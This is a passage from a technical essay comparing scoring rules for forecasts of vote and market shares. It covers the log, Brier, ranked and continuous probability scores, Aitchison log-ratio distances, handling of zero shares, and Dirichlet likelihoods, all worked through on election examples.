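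The design favours the log score. Ranking by the log score picks the forecaster whose forecasts made the observed results more probable, which is the most reliable way to choose when either of two forecasters might be the one reporting the true probabilities. The comparison between the Brier score and the RPS is more informative, because neither has this advantage and they differ only in sensitivity to distance. The RPS, which is sensitive to distance, did worse than the Brier score when the forecasters were close in skill and about as well otherwise.

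Forecasters in real contests are imperfect, and Wheatcroft leaves mostly to future work the question of which kinds of error are preferable. Machete answers part of it. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasts of 60% and 80% have the same expected Brier score, but 60% has the better expected log score because it is less confident. For continuous forecasts whose errors are symmetric in a certain sense, Machete finds that the less confident forecast again has the better expected log score, while the two have the same expected score under the continuous version of the RPS. An evaluator who worries about overconfidence therefore has a further reason to use the log score.

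The evidence for the RPS comes mainly from economics. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2011), in *Scoring rules and survey density forecasts*, scored two-year-ahead forecasts of UK inflation from 36 quarterly Bank of England surveys between 1998 and 2006. Respondents gave probabilities for four ranges of inflation in the first five surveys and for six after that. The choice of score hardly mattered when comparing the average survey forecast with that of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee. The survey average did better on all three scores (0.711 against 0.759 on the Brier score and 0.566 against 0.596 on the RPS), but none of the differences was statistically significant.

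The scores differed more on individual respondents. Of the 16 who replied regularly, four had given zero probability to the range where inflation ended up, a total of 12 times, which makes the log score infinite. Boero and colleagues considered replacing the zeros with small numbers, but decided that the ranking would depend too much on which numbers they chose, so they dropped the log score. The Brier score does not take into account how far inflation lands from the ranges a forecaster favoured. One respondent put all the probability on two ranges in 17 of 36 forecasts. On four occasions when inflation fell in a range this respondent had ruled out, the Brier score was always between 1.50 and 1.58. The RPS separated the four forecasts clearly. For example, if a forecaster gives 50% each to the third and fourth ranges, the Brier score is 1.5 whether inflation lands in the fifth or the sixth,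 while the RPS is 1.25 for the fifth and 2.25 for the sixth.

Boero and colleagues conclude that the RPS is the better score, but part of their argument is circular. They say the RPS ranked the four forecasts correctly because its ranking agreed with their own view that forecasts closer to the outcome are better, which Wheatcroft rejects. Their point about zeros is stronger because it doesn't depend on any opinion about distance.

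Scores that don't use squared differences can also be sensitive to distance. *Sensitivity to distance and baseline distributions in forecast evaluation* (Jose, Nau and Winkler, 2009) constructs families of strictly proper scores with this property. One such score applies the log score, instead of the Brier score, to the yes-or-no question at each boundary. It gives the clustered forecast 0.58 and the scattered one 1.15. Jose, Nau and Winkler's scores can also measure a forecast's value relative to a chosen baseline distribution, whereas the usual scores have a default baseline built in. For the AfD question, equal probabilities for all nine ranges would be a poor baseline, because nobody thought a result above 55% as likely as one between 35% and 40%.

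Counting distance seems more justified for ranges of a vote share than for football results. A draw is a different event from a home win, but the line between 44.9% and 45% exists only because someone wrote the question that way. In Saxony-Anhalt, a forecaster who put all the probability on 45–50% would have missed by little more than a point, while one who put it all on "less than 20%" would have missed by nearly 24. The log score is infinite and the Brier score is 2 for both forecasts, but the RPS is 1 for the first and 5 for the second.

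### From ranges to the continuous score

The ranges themselves are still an arbitrary choice. If the AfD had received 39.9% instead of 40.0%, the crowd's RPS would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.29. Narrower ranges make such jumps smaller. To keep the total from growing as the number of boundaries increases, the evaluator multiplies each squared difference by the width of a range. In the limit, the sum becomes an integral, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

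CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the share is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual share y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The RPS times the range width approaches the integral as the ranges narrow. For example, if the crowd's probability is spread evenly within each range and the lowest range starts at 15%, the RPS times the width is 3.7 points with five-point ranges and 4.5 with one-point ranges, while the integral is 4.7. Changing the actual share from 40.0% to 39.9% changes the CRPS by less than 0.05 points.

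The CRPS has the same units as the share. For a forecast that puts all its probability on a single number, F jumps from 0 to 1 at that number, and the CRPS is the absolute error. The crowd's median of about 36.4%, used as a point forecast, would have scored 7.4 points, so reporting its uncertainty improved the crowd's score by 2.7 points. Euractiv's *Die AfD erzielt bei den Wahlen in Sachsen-Anhalt einen Erdrutschsieg* (2026) reports that the party more than doubled its previous result, so a forecast of no change would have been off by more than 21.9 points.

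*Scaling and Measurement Error Sensitivity of Scoring Rules for Distribution Forecasts* (2019) shows that gross errors in the recorded outcome affect rankings based on the CRPS less than rankings based on the log score. Official vote counts are accurate enough for this difference not to matter, but estimates of market shares often aren't.

### Weighting an entry threshold

The CRPS gives every threshold the same weight, including the 5% that a German party usually needs to enter parliament. An evaluator can make that threshold count for more by adding a weight function w(x):

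weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The score remains proper as long as the evaluator fixes the weights in advance. If all the weight is at 5%, the score reduces to the Brier score for whether the party will fall short of that threshold.

Suppose a party gets 5.2%. One forecaster expected 4.8% and another 6.2%, both with bell curves that have a standard deviation of half a point. The first forecaster's CRPS is 0.24 points and the second's is 0.73, where lower is better. But the first gave the party a 66% chance of missing the 5% threshold, and the second gave it less than 1%. With all the weight at 5%, their scores are 0.43 and 0.0001, so the second is ahead. If the evaluator spreads the weight evenly between 4% and 6%, the scores are 0.24 and 0.60, and the first is ahead again. The right weights therefore depend on why someone wants the forecast. A party's lawyers preparing for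 coalition talks may only need to know whether it will clear the threshold, while a campaign manager would want to know how close it is.

Scoring only the elections in which a small party got in, as the BSW did in Saxony-Anhalt according to RTL, is a mistake. When outcomes are hard to predict, selecting cases by their outcome is bound to make skilful forecasters look bad, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Anyone who gave every small party a 100% chance of entering would have a perfect record on those elections. Weights on thresholds avoid the problem because they apply to every election, including the ones where the party fails to get in.

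### Compositions whose parts have an order

The RPS can also compare one composition with another, in which case the running totals of the outcome are shares instead of zeros and ones. Suppose an AI company divides the computing power it uses to serve customers among small, medium, large and very large models, and the actual split is (20, 40, 30, 10)%.

| Forecast | Small | Medium | Large | Very large | Squared error | RPS |
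|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points too far from medium to large | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ten points too far from small to very large | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Both forecasts put 10 points in the wrong place, so they have the same squared error and the same total variation distance. The second row's RPS is three times as high because its 10 points are three steps from where they belong instead of one. Misplacing 20 points by one step would score 0.04. The penalty for a single misplaced block therefore grows in proportion to the distance and with the square of the number of points.

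On compositions, the RPS is a weighted form of squared error. If dᵢ is the forecast error on part i, then

RPS = −Σ (j − i) dᵢdⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of parts with i < j. Errors in opposite directions add to the penalty, and they add more the further apart the parts are. The best report is still the mean. Each running total is a sum of shares, squared error on a running total is lowest at its mean, and the mean composition has exactly those running totals.

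The formula assumes that all steps are the same size, but age groups often differ in width. For example, 18–24 covers seven years and 35–49 covers fifteen. An evaluator can correct for this by multiplying each squared difference by the distance between the midpoints of the groups on either side of the boundary. Merging two neighbouring groups removes one of the squared terms, so it cannot raise the undivided RPS.

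### Parties and firms have no order

Forecast A in the running example was (40, 39, 19, 2)% for an outcome of (45, 35, 18, 2)%. Its errors are −5, 4, 1 and 0 points, so its running totals are off by −5, −1 and 0 points, and its RPS is 0.0026. If the evaluator lists Party 3 before Party 2, the running totals are off by −5, −4 and 0 points, and the RPS is 0.0041. Across all 24 possible orders, the RPS ranges from 0.0017 to 0.0066, even though the forecast and the outcome stay the same.

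Forecast B has a lower RPS than A in every order, but other comparisons depend on how the parties are ordered. Forecast C, at (41, 35, 22, 2)%, moves four points from Party 1 to Party 3. In the original order, C's RPS is 0.0032, worse than A's 0.0026. With Parties 2 and 3 exchanged, C scores better, with an RPS of 0.0016 against A's 0.0041. Someone who sorts the table alphabetically could reach the opposite conclusion from someone who sorts it by size.

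An evaluator could defend using the ranked probability score for elections by ordering parties from left to right. This would make sense if the evaluator thinks confusing two neighbouring left-wing parties is a smaller mistake than confusing the far left with the far right. But regional and single-issue parties have no obvious place in that order, and the evaluator would have to publish it before seeing any forecasts.

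Averaging the RPS over every possible order of the parties would remove its dependence on the order chosen. With four parties, the average is always five-sixths of the squared error, which gives 0.0035 for A and 0.0027 for C. The fraction depends on the number of parties but not on the forecast, so the average ranks forecasts exactly as they are ranked by squared error, which needs no order.

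## Log-ratio and Aitchison distances

Relative entropy penalizes a 1.5-point miss on a small party more than the same miss on a large one. The Aitchison distance goes further, because it compares only the ratios between parts. It is named after the statistician John Aitchison, who set out the log-ratio approach to compositions in a 1982 paper and a 1986 book.

Aitchison worked mainly with incomplete compositions. Greenacre and Erb give examples from his book, including rock samples with five measured components and household spending on four groups of goods.

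Leaving out some shares and rescaling the rest doesn't change the ratios between those that remain, but it can greatly change the errors in percentage points. Suppose three firms have (10, 10, 80)% of a market and the forecast was (12, 8, 80)%. The total variation distance is 2 points. If the evaluator drops the largest firm and rescales, the outcome becomes (50, 50)%, the forecast becomes (60, 40)%, and the distance rises to 10 points. In both cases, the ratio of the first firm's share to the second's is 1.5 in the forecast and 1 in the outcome.

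Aitchison took logarithms because plain ratios are asymmetric. "Twice as large" is 2 and "half as large" is 0.5, which are different distances from 1, but their natural logarithms, 0.69 and −0.69, are the same distance from 0.

### Three ways to write log-ratios

*A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (Tang, Nordhausen and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to turn a composition into log-ratios. The *additive* transform picks one part as the reference, divides each of the other parts by it and takes the logarithm. With Party 1 as the reference, the outcome (45, 35, 18, 2)% becomes (−0.25, −0.92, −3.11). Distances between these lists depend on the reference. Forecast B is 1.39 from the outcome if Party 1 is the reference and 2.45 if Party 4 is, so a score based on these distances would fail the arbitrary-choices test.

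The *centred* transform divides every part by the geometric mean of all the parts, g(y), which is the K-th root of their product:

clrᵢ(y) = log(yᵢ / g(y))

The geometric mean of the outcome is 15.4%, and the centred log-ratios are 1.07, 0.82, 0.15 and −2.04. Centred log-ratios always sum to zero, which causes problems for statistical methods that need values that can vary freely.

The *isometric* transform avoids that by using only K − 1 numbers. One version, in Allard and Marchant (2015), *Means and covariance functions for geostatistical compositional data*, compares the first part with the second, then the first two with the third, and so on. With four parts, the three numbers are log(y₁/y₂)/√2, log(y₁y₂/y₃²)/√6 and log(y₁y₂y₃/y₄³)/√12. Dividing by the square roots makes the ordinary distance between two sets of these numbers equal to the distance between the corresponding centred log-ratios.

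The Aitchison distance is that common value:

d(y, p) = √ Σ (clrᵢ(y) − clrᵢ(p))²

The Aitchison distance also equals the square root of (1/K) Σ (log(yᵢ/yⱼ) − log(pᵢ/pⱼ))², summed over all pairs of parts. Every ratio therefore has equal weight, and the order of the parts doesn't matter. Evaluators can compute energy scores for whole distributions in the same log-ratio coordinates.

### Why forecast B does so badly

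The quickest way to calculate the distance is to take log(pᵢ/yᵢ) for each part, subtract the average over the parts, square the results, add them up and take the square root.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 | Sum | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: log(pᵢ/yᵢ) | −0.118 | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.044 | |
| A: squared after subtracting the average | 0.0166 | 0.0094 | 0.0018 | 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.17 |
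| B: log(pᵢ/yᵢ) | 0 | 0 | 0.080 | −1.386 | −1.306 | |
| B: squared after subtracting the average | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.165 | 1.123 | 1.502 | 1.23 |

A does far better than B by Aitchison distance, although B had the lower squared error. Relative entropy also favoured A, but B's relative entropy was only 2.5 times A's, while its squared Aitchison distance is 54 times A's. B predicted the shares of Parties 1 and 2 exactly, but each still adds 0.107 to B's total because B has the ratios of their shares to Party 4's wrong by a factor of four.

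If B had forecast 1% for Party 4 and 19% for Party 3, relative entropy would have ranked it ahead of A. Its Aitchison distance would still have been 0.62, and B overtakes A on that measure only once its forecast for Party 4 reaches about 1.7%. At 1.6%, a miss of 0.4 points on a tiny party still adds more to the distance than A's misses of five and four points on the two largest.

In a random sample of 1,000 voters, chance alone typically produces a miss of 0.4 points for a 2% party. For small errors, the distance divides each miss by the party's share, while sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the share. If the forecast were simply the result of a random sample of n voters, the expected squared distance would be about (1 − 1/K) Σ 1/(n yᵢ). For this election and 1,000 voters, that gives 0.045, and Party 4 accounts for 82% of it. Under relative entropy, Party 4 would account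 for about a third of the expected score. A's squared distance is 0.028, so despite its large errors on the main parties, A would score better than the average for unbiased polls of 1,000 people and would beat nearly half of them. With noise of this kind, the score mostly measures luck with the smallest party and does poorly on the few-questions test.

### The log-ratio centre

The squared Aitchison distance is squared error applied to the centred log-ratios. The best report is therefore the composition whose centred log-ratios equal their expected values. To find it, a forecaster averages the logarithm of each share, undoes the logarithm and rescales:

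centreᵢ = exp(E[log Yᵢ]) / Σⱼ exp(E[log Yⱼ])

Statisticians call this the centre of the distribution. The 2008 paper *The normal distribution in some constrained sample spaces* credits Aitchison and later work by Pawlowsky and Egozcue with defining it as the composition that minimizes the expected squared distance.

For the party that is equally likely to get 1% or 9% of the vote, the geometric mean of the two possible shares is 3%. The geometric mean of everyone else's combined share, 99% or 91%, is 94.9%. Rescaling these means to sum to 100% gives the party 3.1%. The expected squared distance is 0.65 for a report of 3.1% and 0.78 for a report of 5%, the party's mean share. As with squared error, the evaluator should take the square root only after averaging, because in this two-part example the expected unsquared distance is the same for every report from 1% to 9%.

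Evaluators can choose 3.1% rather than 5% as the target, and forecasters can meet it if they know about it. But evaluators do not always score the forecast that matches their target. Katz and Maierhofer (2025), in *Forecasting the U.S. Renewable-Energy Mix*, forecast the monthly shares of seven renewable energy sources from 61 starting dates, up to a year ahead. They measured point accuracy with the Aitchison distance but applied it to the mean of each model's simulated outcomes rather than the centre. The mean and the centre differ more in wider distributions, so this slightly disadvantages models that produce them. The Dirichlet model and the main log-ratio model were level for the first eight months of the forecast and within 0.02 of each other after that. The mismatch could explain part of a gap that small.

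The centre can also give a party a different share from the one it is certain to get, which is harder to defend as a choice. Allard and Marchant consider two compositions, (60, 30, 10)% and (30, 30, 40)%. If these are equally likely results of an election, the second party is certain to get 30%, but the log-ratio centre gives it 32.5%. If the evaluator merges the other two parties into one line, the centre gives it 30%. A forecaster who is certain about one party's share would have to report different numbers for it depending on whether the evaluator lists its rivals separately or together.

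Allard and Marchant prove that, with three or more parts, weighted arithmetic means with the same weights for every part are the only summaries of several compositions that meet three conditions. The summary must vary smoothly with the data, equal x when every composition is x, and give each part a value that does not depend on how the rest is divided.

*A data-based power transformation for compositional data* (Tsagris, Preston and Wood, 2011) gives an example in which the log-ratio centre falls outside the range of the data. In its 30 constructed compositions, the first part was always between 42% and 44%, while the second ranged from 0.07% to 41%. The first part's arithmetic mean was 43.1%, but its log-ratio centre was 47.8%, higher than any of the 30 values. This happened because a few tiny values lowered the second part's geometric mean, and rescaling the geometric means to sum to 100%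 then raised the shares of the other parts.

Aitchison similarly criticised the arithmetic mean. In a 1989 paper that Allard and Marchant quote, he called it "clearly useless as a measure of location" for curved clouds of data, since it can fall outside the cloud. Tsagris and colleagues found an example in three components of the rock hongite, where the log-ratio centre lay inside the cloud and the arithmetic mean lay outside. Depending on the shape of the data, either the log-ratio centre or the arithmetic mean can be untypical.

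For votes, the stronger argument for the mean is that votes add up. Firth and Sammut argue that models of quantities that add up should target the arithmetic mean. If the party won 1% in one district and 9% in another with the same number of voters, it would have 5% of all the votes. The log-ratio centre of the two districts, 3.1%, does not correspond to any count of ballots.

### Merging parts into "other"

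If the evaluator combines Parties 3 and 4, the outcome becomes (45, 35, 20)%, forecast B becomes exactly right, and its distance falls from 1.23 to 0. A's distance stays at about 0.17. Erb and Ay (2020) prove in *The Information-Geometric Perspective of Compositional Data Analysis* that merging parts never increases the Aitchison distance. The same holds for relative entropy. Distances therefore tend to look smaller in elections where the official table groups many parties under "other".

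Dropping parts cannot increase the distance either. In the example with three firms, the distance is 0.287 with or without the largest firm. But dropping parts can reverse a ranking. Without Party 4, B's distance is 0.07 and A's is 0.17. Aitchison's principle of *subcompositional coherence* guarantees only that the ratios between the remaining parts stay the same, and whether B beats A depends on which ratios the evaluator counts.

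Some log-ratio specialists object to adding parts together at all. *Amalgamations in a hierarchy as a way of variable selection* (2025) quotes a leading textbook by Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues: "Amalgamation is incompatible with the techniques presented in this book". They instead combine parts by taking geometric means, which makes the formulas simpler. But the geometric mean of Party 3's 18% and Party 4's 2% is 6%, although the two parties together won 20% of the vote. Erb and Ay point out that a geometric mean of probabilities has no straightforward interpretation as a probability. The 20% is the chance that a ballot drawn at random is for one of the two parties, so an election forecaster has little reason to prefer the 6%.

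### Parts with a share of zero

A logarithm of zero is infinite, and Aitchison acknowledged in 1982 that the method does not allow zeros. Relative entropy is more forgiving. If a party receives no votes, its own term is zero, and a forecast that gave it 1%, with the other parties in the right proportions, scores 0.010. Only a zero in the forecast can make relative entropy infinite. The Aitchison distance is infinite if either the forecast or the outcome is zero, and undefined if both are. (Dirichlet densities can also be zero or infinite at a share of zero.)

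Evaluators usually replace a zero share with a small number, and the score depends heavily on that number. Suppose one of four parties gets no votes, and a forecaster gave it 1% and got the proportions among the other three right. The distance is about 2.0 if the evaluator replaces the zero with 0.1%, and about 4.0 with 0.01%. Each further division by ten adds about 2.0, so the distance keeps growing as the replacement gets smaller. Whether replacing the zero makes sense at all depends on why the share is zero.

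A party that does not stand in an election has a vote share of zero. According to *Modelling structural zeros in compositional data via a zero-censored multivariate normal model* (2022), replacing such a zero with any positive number is inappropriate. If the list of candidates is known before the forecasts, the evaluator can leave the absent party out of that election's forecasts and outcome. If a party may still withdraw, it is better to ask forecasters for the probability that it stands and for the division of the vote in each case. The evaluator can then score the probability with the Brier score and the forecast for the case that occurred with a score for shares. Hanretty (2021), in *Forecasting multiparty by-elections using Dirichlet regression*, modelled 468 British by-elections since the war, in many of which some parties did not stand, and avoided the difficulty by reporting errors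 in percentage points. The mean absolute error was 4.0 for the model and 3.6 for by-election polls.

Some zeros stand for parts too small to record. A party with 0.3% of the vote appears as 0% in a table of whole percentages, and Tang and colleagues mention households that report no spending on alcohol because they bought none during a short survey. The true value is positive but unknown, so it is reasonable to replace the zero with an estimate. The usual method, *multiplicative replacement*, replaces each zero with a small value δ and multiplies every other part by one minus the total inserted, which keeps the ratios among the recorded parts unchanged. Tang and colleagues report that statisticians commonly set δ at 50% to 70% of the smallest recordable value, often 65%. More elaborate methods fit a curve to the part's recorded values and estimate what lies below the recording limit, or predict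 the missing value from the other parts.

These methods are useful for estimating averages and correlations across many compositions, but less suitable for scoring a single outcome. Suppose two forecasters have the three larger parties in the right proportions, but one gives the fourth party 1% and the other 0.01%. The party gets a few votes, well under 0.05%. The table applies the 65% rule to the published result.

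| Official results rounded to | Value inserted | Distance of the 1% forecast | Distance of the 0.01% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages | 0.325% | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| One decimal place | 0.0325% | 2.98 | 1.02 |

The votes and forecasts are the same in both rows, but which forecaster wins depends on the electoral office's rounding. An evaluator should use the vote counts where they exist. Otherwise, it would be safer to compute the ranking for a range of inserted values and treat it as unsettled if the order changes. Some of the methods insert random values below the limit, which would add luck to the score.

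A forecast may have a zero for a company that launched or a party that formed after the forecaster wrote the list. If the newcomer takes 6% of a market with four parts, and the forecast had the others in the right proportions, its distance is 3.6 if the evaluator replaces the zero with 0.1% and 5.6 if the evaluator uses 0.01%. The score then depends on a number the forecaster never gave. Including an "others" line from the start avoids this, since the evaluator can count the newcomer there, but it gives no extra credit to anyone who foresaw that particular newcomer. Announcing in advance that any forecast below 0.1% will count as 0.1% also works better than replacing zeros afterwards, because forecasters know the rule when they choose their numbers.

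Small positive shares cause a milder form of the same problem. According to *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026), forecasting methods built on log-ratios can perform poorly when market shares approach zero.

### The argument over log-ratio analysis

*Robust Principal Component Analysis for Compositional Tables* (2019) sets out the strict position that only ratios carry relevant information, so analysts should replace ordinary distances with Aitchison's. Defenders of this position point out that changing the units of measurement or rescaling does not change the Aitchison distance. For example, a forecast whose shares add up to 100.1% gets the same distance before and after the evaluator rescales it to 100%. The distance also stays the same if someone multiplies each part by its own factor, using the same factors for the forecast and the outcome,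 and then rescales both.

This last property suits quantities that grow in proportion to their size. If a market is split into one firm and the rest, a forecast that doubles the firm's true odds is the same distance from the outcome whether it gives 2% to a firm that got 1% or 46% to a firm that got 30%. If a new product's customers double every few months, an evaluator may well regard those errors as equally bad misjudgements of growth.

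*Compositional Synthetic Controls* (Boussim, 2026) gives an economic reason to expect proportional behaviour in votes and budgets. In a standard model of choice, each option has an attractiveness V, and its share is exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the options. The log-ratio of two shares is therefore the difference between the two options' attractiveness. If something makes one party more attractive by the same amount everywhere, its ratios to the other parties change by the same factor in every region, so log-ratio comparisons between regions are unaffected. Percentage-point comparisons do change, because the same increase in attractiveness changes a party's share by more points at 40% than at 2%.

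Boussim tested the two distances on synthetic controls. This method estimates what would have happened to a place without a policy by blending other places that resembled it before the policy, so the researcher has to choose how to measure resemblance. In simulations, with errors measured in shares, the log-ratio version was 3% more accurate when the data came from a log-ratio model and 2% more accurate when they came from an economic model of budget allocation. The percentage version was 11% more accurate when the data came from a model in which influences on shares add up. Boussim discounts this last result because such a model can predict negative shares and has no natural basis in theories of choice. Even so, the results support matching the distance to the process behind the data more than they support using one distance for all compositions.

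The choice of distance also mattered with real data. Boussim studied how a cut in New York's state school aid changed the division of school funding between federal, state and local sources. The effect was statistically significant under the log-ratio distance (p = 0.040) but not under the percentage distance (p = 0.140). State and local funding each made up about 46% of the total, so they dominated the percentage comparison. The log-ratio comparison also required matching the federal share, which was about 7%.

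Greenacre and Erb, who consider ratios optional for complete compositions, give examples that favour different scales. In predicting people's health from how they spent the day, the log-ratio model fitted slightly better, even after the authors replaced the zeros. In predicting a fish's habitat from its stomach contents, the model using plain percentages fitted better. The time-use models also gave different effect sizes: swapping an hour of sleep for an hour of work went with an increase in self-rated health, on a four-point scale, of 0.065 points with untransformed data and 0.034 with log-ratios.

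Tsagris and colleagues take a middle position, using a parameter α fitted to the data. They raise every share to the power α, rescale, and measure the ordinary distance between the results, multiplied by K/α. At α = 1 this is the ordinary distance up to a constant, and as α approaches zero it becomes the Aitchison distance. The best-fitting α for a set of lake sediments was 0.36. Any positive α allows zeros, but the choice of α can change which forecast scores better. Forecast B is ahead of A at α = 0.7 and behind it at 0.6, so an evaluator would have to fix α before seeing the forecasts.

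Firth and Sammut argue that a researcher may assume the principle of coherence, which holds that the true ratio of two parts doesn't depend on which other parts exist, but should build it into a model rather than impose it on data that contain errors and zeros. They propose a distance that divides each difference in shares by the average share of that part, then subtracts the average of these results over the parts, as the Aitchison distance does with logarithms. The two distances are similar for compositions that are close together.

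An evaluator could adapt this into a score by dividing by a fixed reference, such as the previous result. If the previous result was (40, 40, 16, 4)%, A's distance would be 0.17 and B's would be 0.36. B's would be 0.48 if it had forecast zero for Party 4 and 20% for Party 3, and a zero in the outcome would cause no difficulty either. Because the reference is fixed, the square of this distance is a weighted squared error, so a forecaster does best by reporting the mean. However, the evaluator has to choose the reference and give a positive value to any party that was absent last time.

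*The chiPower transformation* (2022) treats coherence as the main advantage of log-ratios and their inability to handle zeros as the main disadvantage. It suggests that other transformations may be close enough to coherent for most purposes. Giving up exact coherence to avoid the problem with zeros seems worthwhile when the list of parties is fixed.

### When the question is about ratios

The Aitchison distance works best when different sources track different sets of parts, when growth is proportional, and when every part is large enough that rounding and sampling noise barely affect its logarithm. A forecast of how four established cloud providers will divide their combined sales could meet all three conditions, but an election with a dozen parties below 1% meets none.

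Often, though, a question concerns just one ratio, such as whether an AI company will use twice as much computing power for serving customers as for training, or how far the leading party will be ahead of the runner-up. The evaluator can score the error in that log-ratio and ignore the others. In the running example, Party 1 got 1.29 times as many votes as Party 2. A predicted 1.03 times as many, an error of 0.23 in the log-ratio, and B predicted the ratio exactly. B's forecast for Party 4, which gave B the worse Aitchison distance, doesn't affect this score.

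## Dirichlet likelihoods

Percentage-point errors, relative entropy and the Aitchison distance all compare one composition with another, so they can't score how well a forecaster judged the uncertainty. Scoring that requires a forecast in the form of a probability distribution, and the standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution. It is determined by a mean composition p and a single concentration number κ, which sets how tightly outcomes gather around that mean.

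The density that the forecast gives to an outcome y is

f(y) = [Γ(κ) / ∏ Γ(κpᵢ)] × ∏ yᵢ^(κpᵢ − 1)

where ∏ is a product over all parts and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions (Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers). The fraction in front makes the total probability equal 1. The log score is minus the logarithm of this density:

−log f(y) = Σ log Γ(κpᵢ) − log Γ(κ) − Σ (κpᵢ − 1) log yᵢ

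The score is often negative, because a density can exceed 1. Only differences between forecasters' scores on the same outcome matter, because the level of the score depends on the units. In a four-party election, measuring shares in percentage points instead of fractions would add 13.8 to every forecaster's score.

### From a stated uncertainty to a concentration

Many people can say how far off they expect to be, even though few think in concentrations. Under a Dirichlet, part i has standard deviation s = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(κ + 1)), so the concentration is κ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/s² − 1. A forecaster who expects a party to get 35%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, has a concentration of 0.2275/0.0009 − 1, or about 252. The party's share in a random sample of κ + 1 voters has the same standard deviation, so this forecaster claims to be about as accurate as a perfectly random poll of 253 people on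 election day.

Researchers have also estimated concentrations from past elections. In *Simulating Party Shares*, Cohen and Hanretty fitted Dirichlet distributions to 813 elections in 37 countries. They calculated the mean shares with a formula that uses only the number of parties (with five, the largest gets 45% and the next 27%). The best concentration for vote shares was about 50, and the resulting 90% ranges contained 88% of the actual shares. Hanretty's model of British by-elections has a concentration of 20.

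| Basis | Concentration | Standard deviation of a 35% party | Standard deviation of a 2% party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 1,000 voters | 999 | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Forecaster who states 3 points for the 35% party | 252 | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Cohen and Hanretty, vote shares | 50 | 6.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Hanretty, by-elections | 20 | 10.4 points | 3.1 points |

A forecaster can also choose a prior for the concentration by considering how likely particular events should be. Before fitting the by-election model, Hanretty looked for concentrations that would make two surprises unlikely but possible. At a concentration of 5, a Conservative candidate had about a 2.5% chance of falling below 5% of the vote. Above 18, the chance that "all others" would come first dropped below 2.5%. Hanretty started from a bell curve centred at 11.5, midway between the two, and updated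 it with the data.

### What one concentration cannot express

The last column of the table follows from the others. A forecaster who gives the 35% party a standard deviation of 3 points must give a 2% party 0.9 points, whatever they believe about it. That leaves the small party about one chance in 200 of reaching 5%. If the forecaster thinks 1.5 points is more realistic for the small party, they have to lower the concentration to 86. The small party's chance of reaching 5% then rises to about one in 20, but the 35% party's standard deviation rises to 5.1 points.

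*How Should Candidates Be Weighted under Open-List Proportional Representation?* (2026) models votes for candidates on the same party list and treats the concentration as random, on the grounds that there is no reason to expect one value across countries, parties and elections. Hanretty let the concentration vary between contests, depending on how many national polls were available, whether the seat was in Scotland or Wales, and how well smaller parties had done there before. This lowered the average error only from 4.1 to 4.0 points when each by-election was left out of the data in turn. Hanretty notes that this approach allows for unpredictable elections but not for unpredictable parties.

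The Dirichlet also fixes how parties move together. The correlation between parts i and j is

−√( pᵢpⱼ / ((1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)) )

which is always negative and depends only on the means. For two parties on 35% it is −0.54. If one of them finishes 7 points above its expected share, the others lose those points in proportion to their own expected shares, so the other 35% party is expected to lose 3.8. (Hanretty's appendix uses this formula to set starting assumptions but puts the correlation at −0.29, which is the value before the square root, and so expects a loss of only 2 points.)

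Voters often don't behave this way. A government scandal may help two protest parties at once, and a left-wing party's losses may go mostly to its left-wing neighbour. Two parties can both finish above their means in a single draw from a Dirichlet, but no choice of p and κ can make them tend to rise together. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a study of simulated Czech voters, compares the correlations between parties in the predictions with those in the official results, partly to see whether the blocs of allied parties appear.

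The *logistic-normal* distribution removes both restrictions. The forecaster models the log-ratios of the parts with a multivariate normal distribution, in which each log-ratio has its own spread and each pair its own correlation. Suppose two protest parties are forecast to win about 10% and 8% of the vote. For each party, take the log of its share divided by the share going to neither party, and suppose these two log-ratios each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9. The parties' shares then have a correlation of about 0.85, and their combined share has a standard deviation of 4.3 points. A Dirichlet that gives the larger party the same standard deviation, 2.5 points, implies a correlation of −0.10 and a standard deviation of only 3.2 points for the combined share. The two distributions would therefore give quite different probabilities that the parties could jointly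 block a coalition.

This flexibility requires many more parameters. With eight parties, a logistic-normal has 7 means and 28 variances and covariances, while a Dirichlet has 8 parameters. National elections seldom provide enough data to estimate 35 parameters. The logistic-normal also has no simple formula for the mean shares, so forecasters have to simulate them. Shares of zero remain a problem. If an evaluator centers a logistic-normal on each point forecast, with the same spread for every forecast and in all log-ratio directions, the log score ranks forecasts exactly as the squared Aitchison distance does.

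### Giving every point forecast the same concentration

An evaluator who has only point forecasts can still compute a Dirichlet score by treating each forecast as the mean and choosing one concentration for everybody. Stirling's approximation to the gamma function shows what this rewards:

log Γ(x) ≈ x log x − x − ½ log x + ½ log 2π

Substituting it into the log score, and collecting terms, gives

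−log f(y) ≈ κ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/yᵢ) − ½ Σ log pᵢ + (terms that are the same for every forecaster)

The sum multiplied by κ, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/yᵢ), is the relative entropy from the multinomial likelihood, Σ yᵢ log(yᵢ/pᵢ), with the forecast and the outcome swapped. Feng (2021) derives the limits for large samples and large concentrations in *Large Deviations For Randomly Weighted Sums of Random Measures* and points out the swap.

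The reversal makes sense if we think of the forecast as a poll. The multinomial formula treats the outcome as a sample drawn from the forecast, while the Dirichlet treats the forecast as a sample of κ people drawn from the outcome. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) describes the same reversal between predicting a sample and inferring the population it came from.

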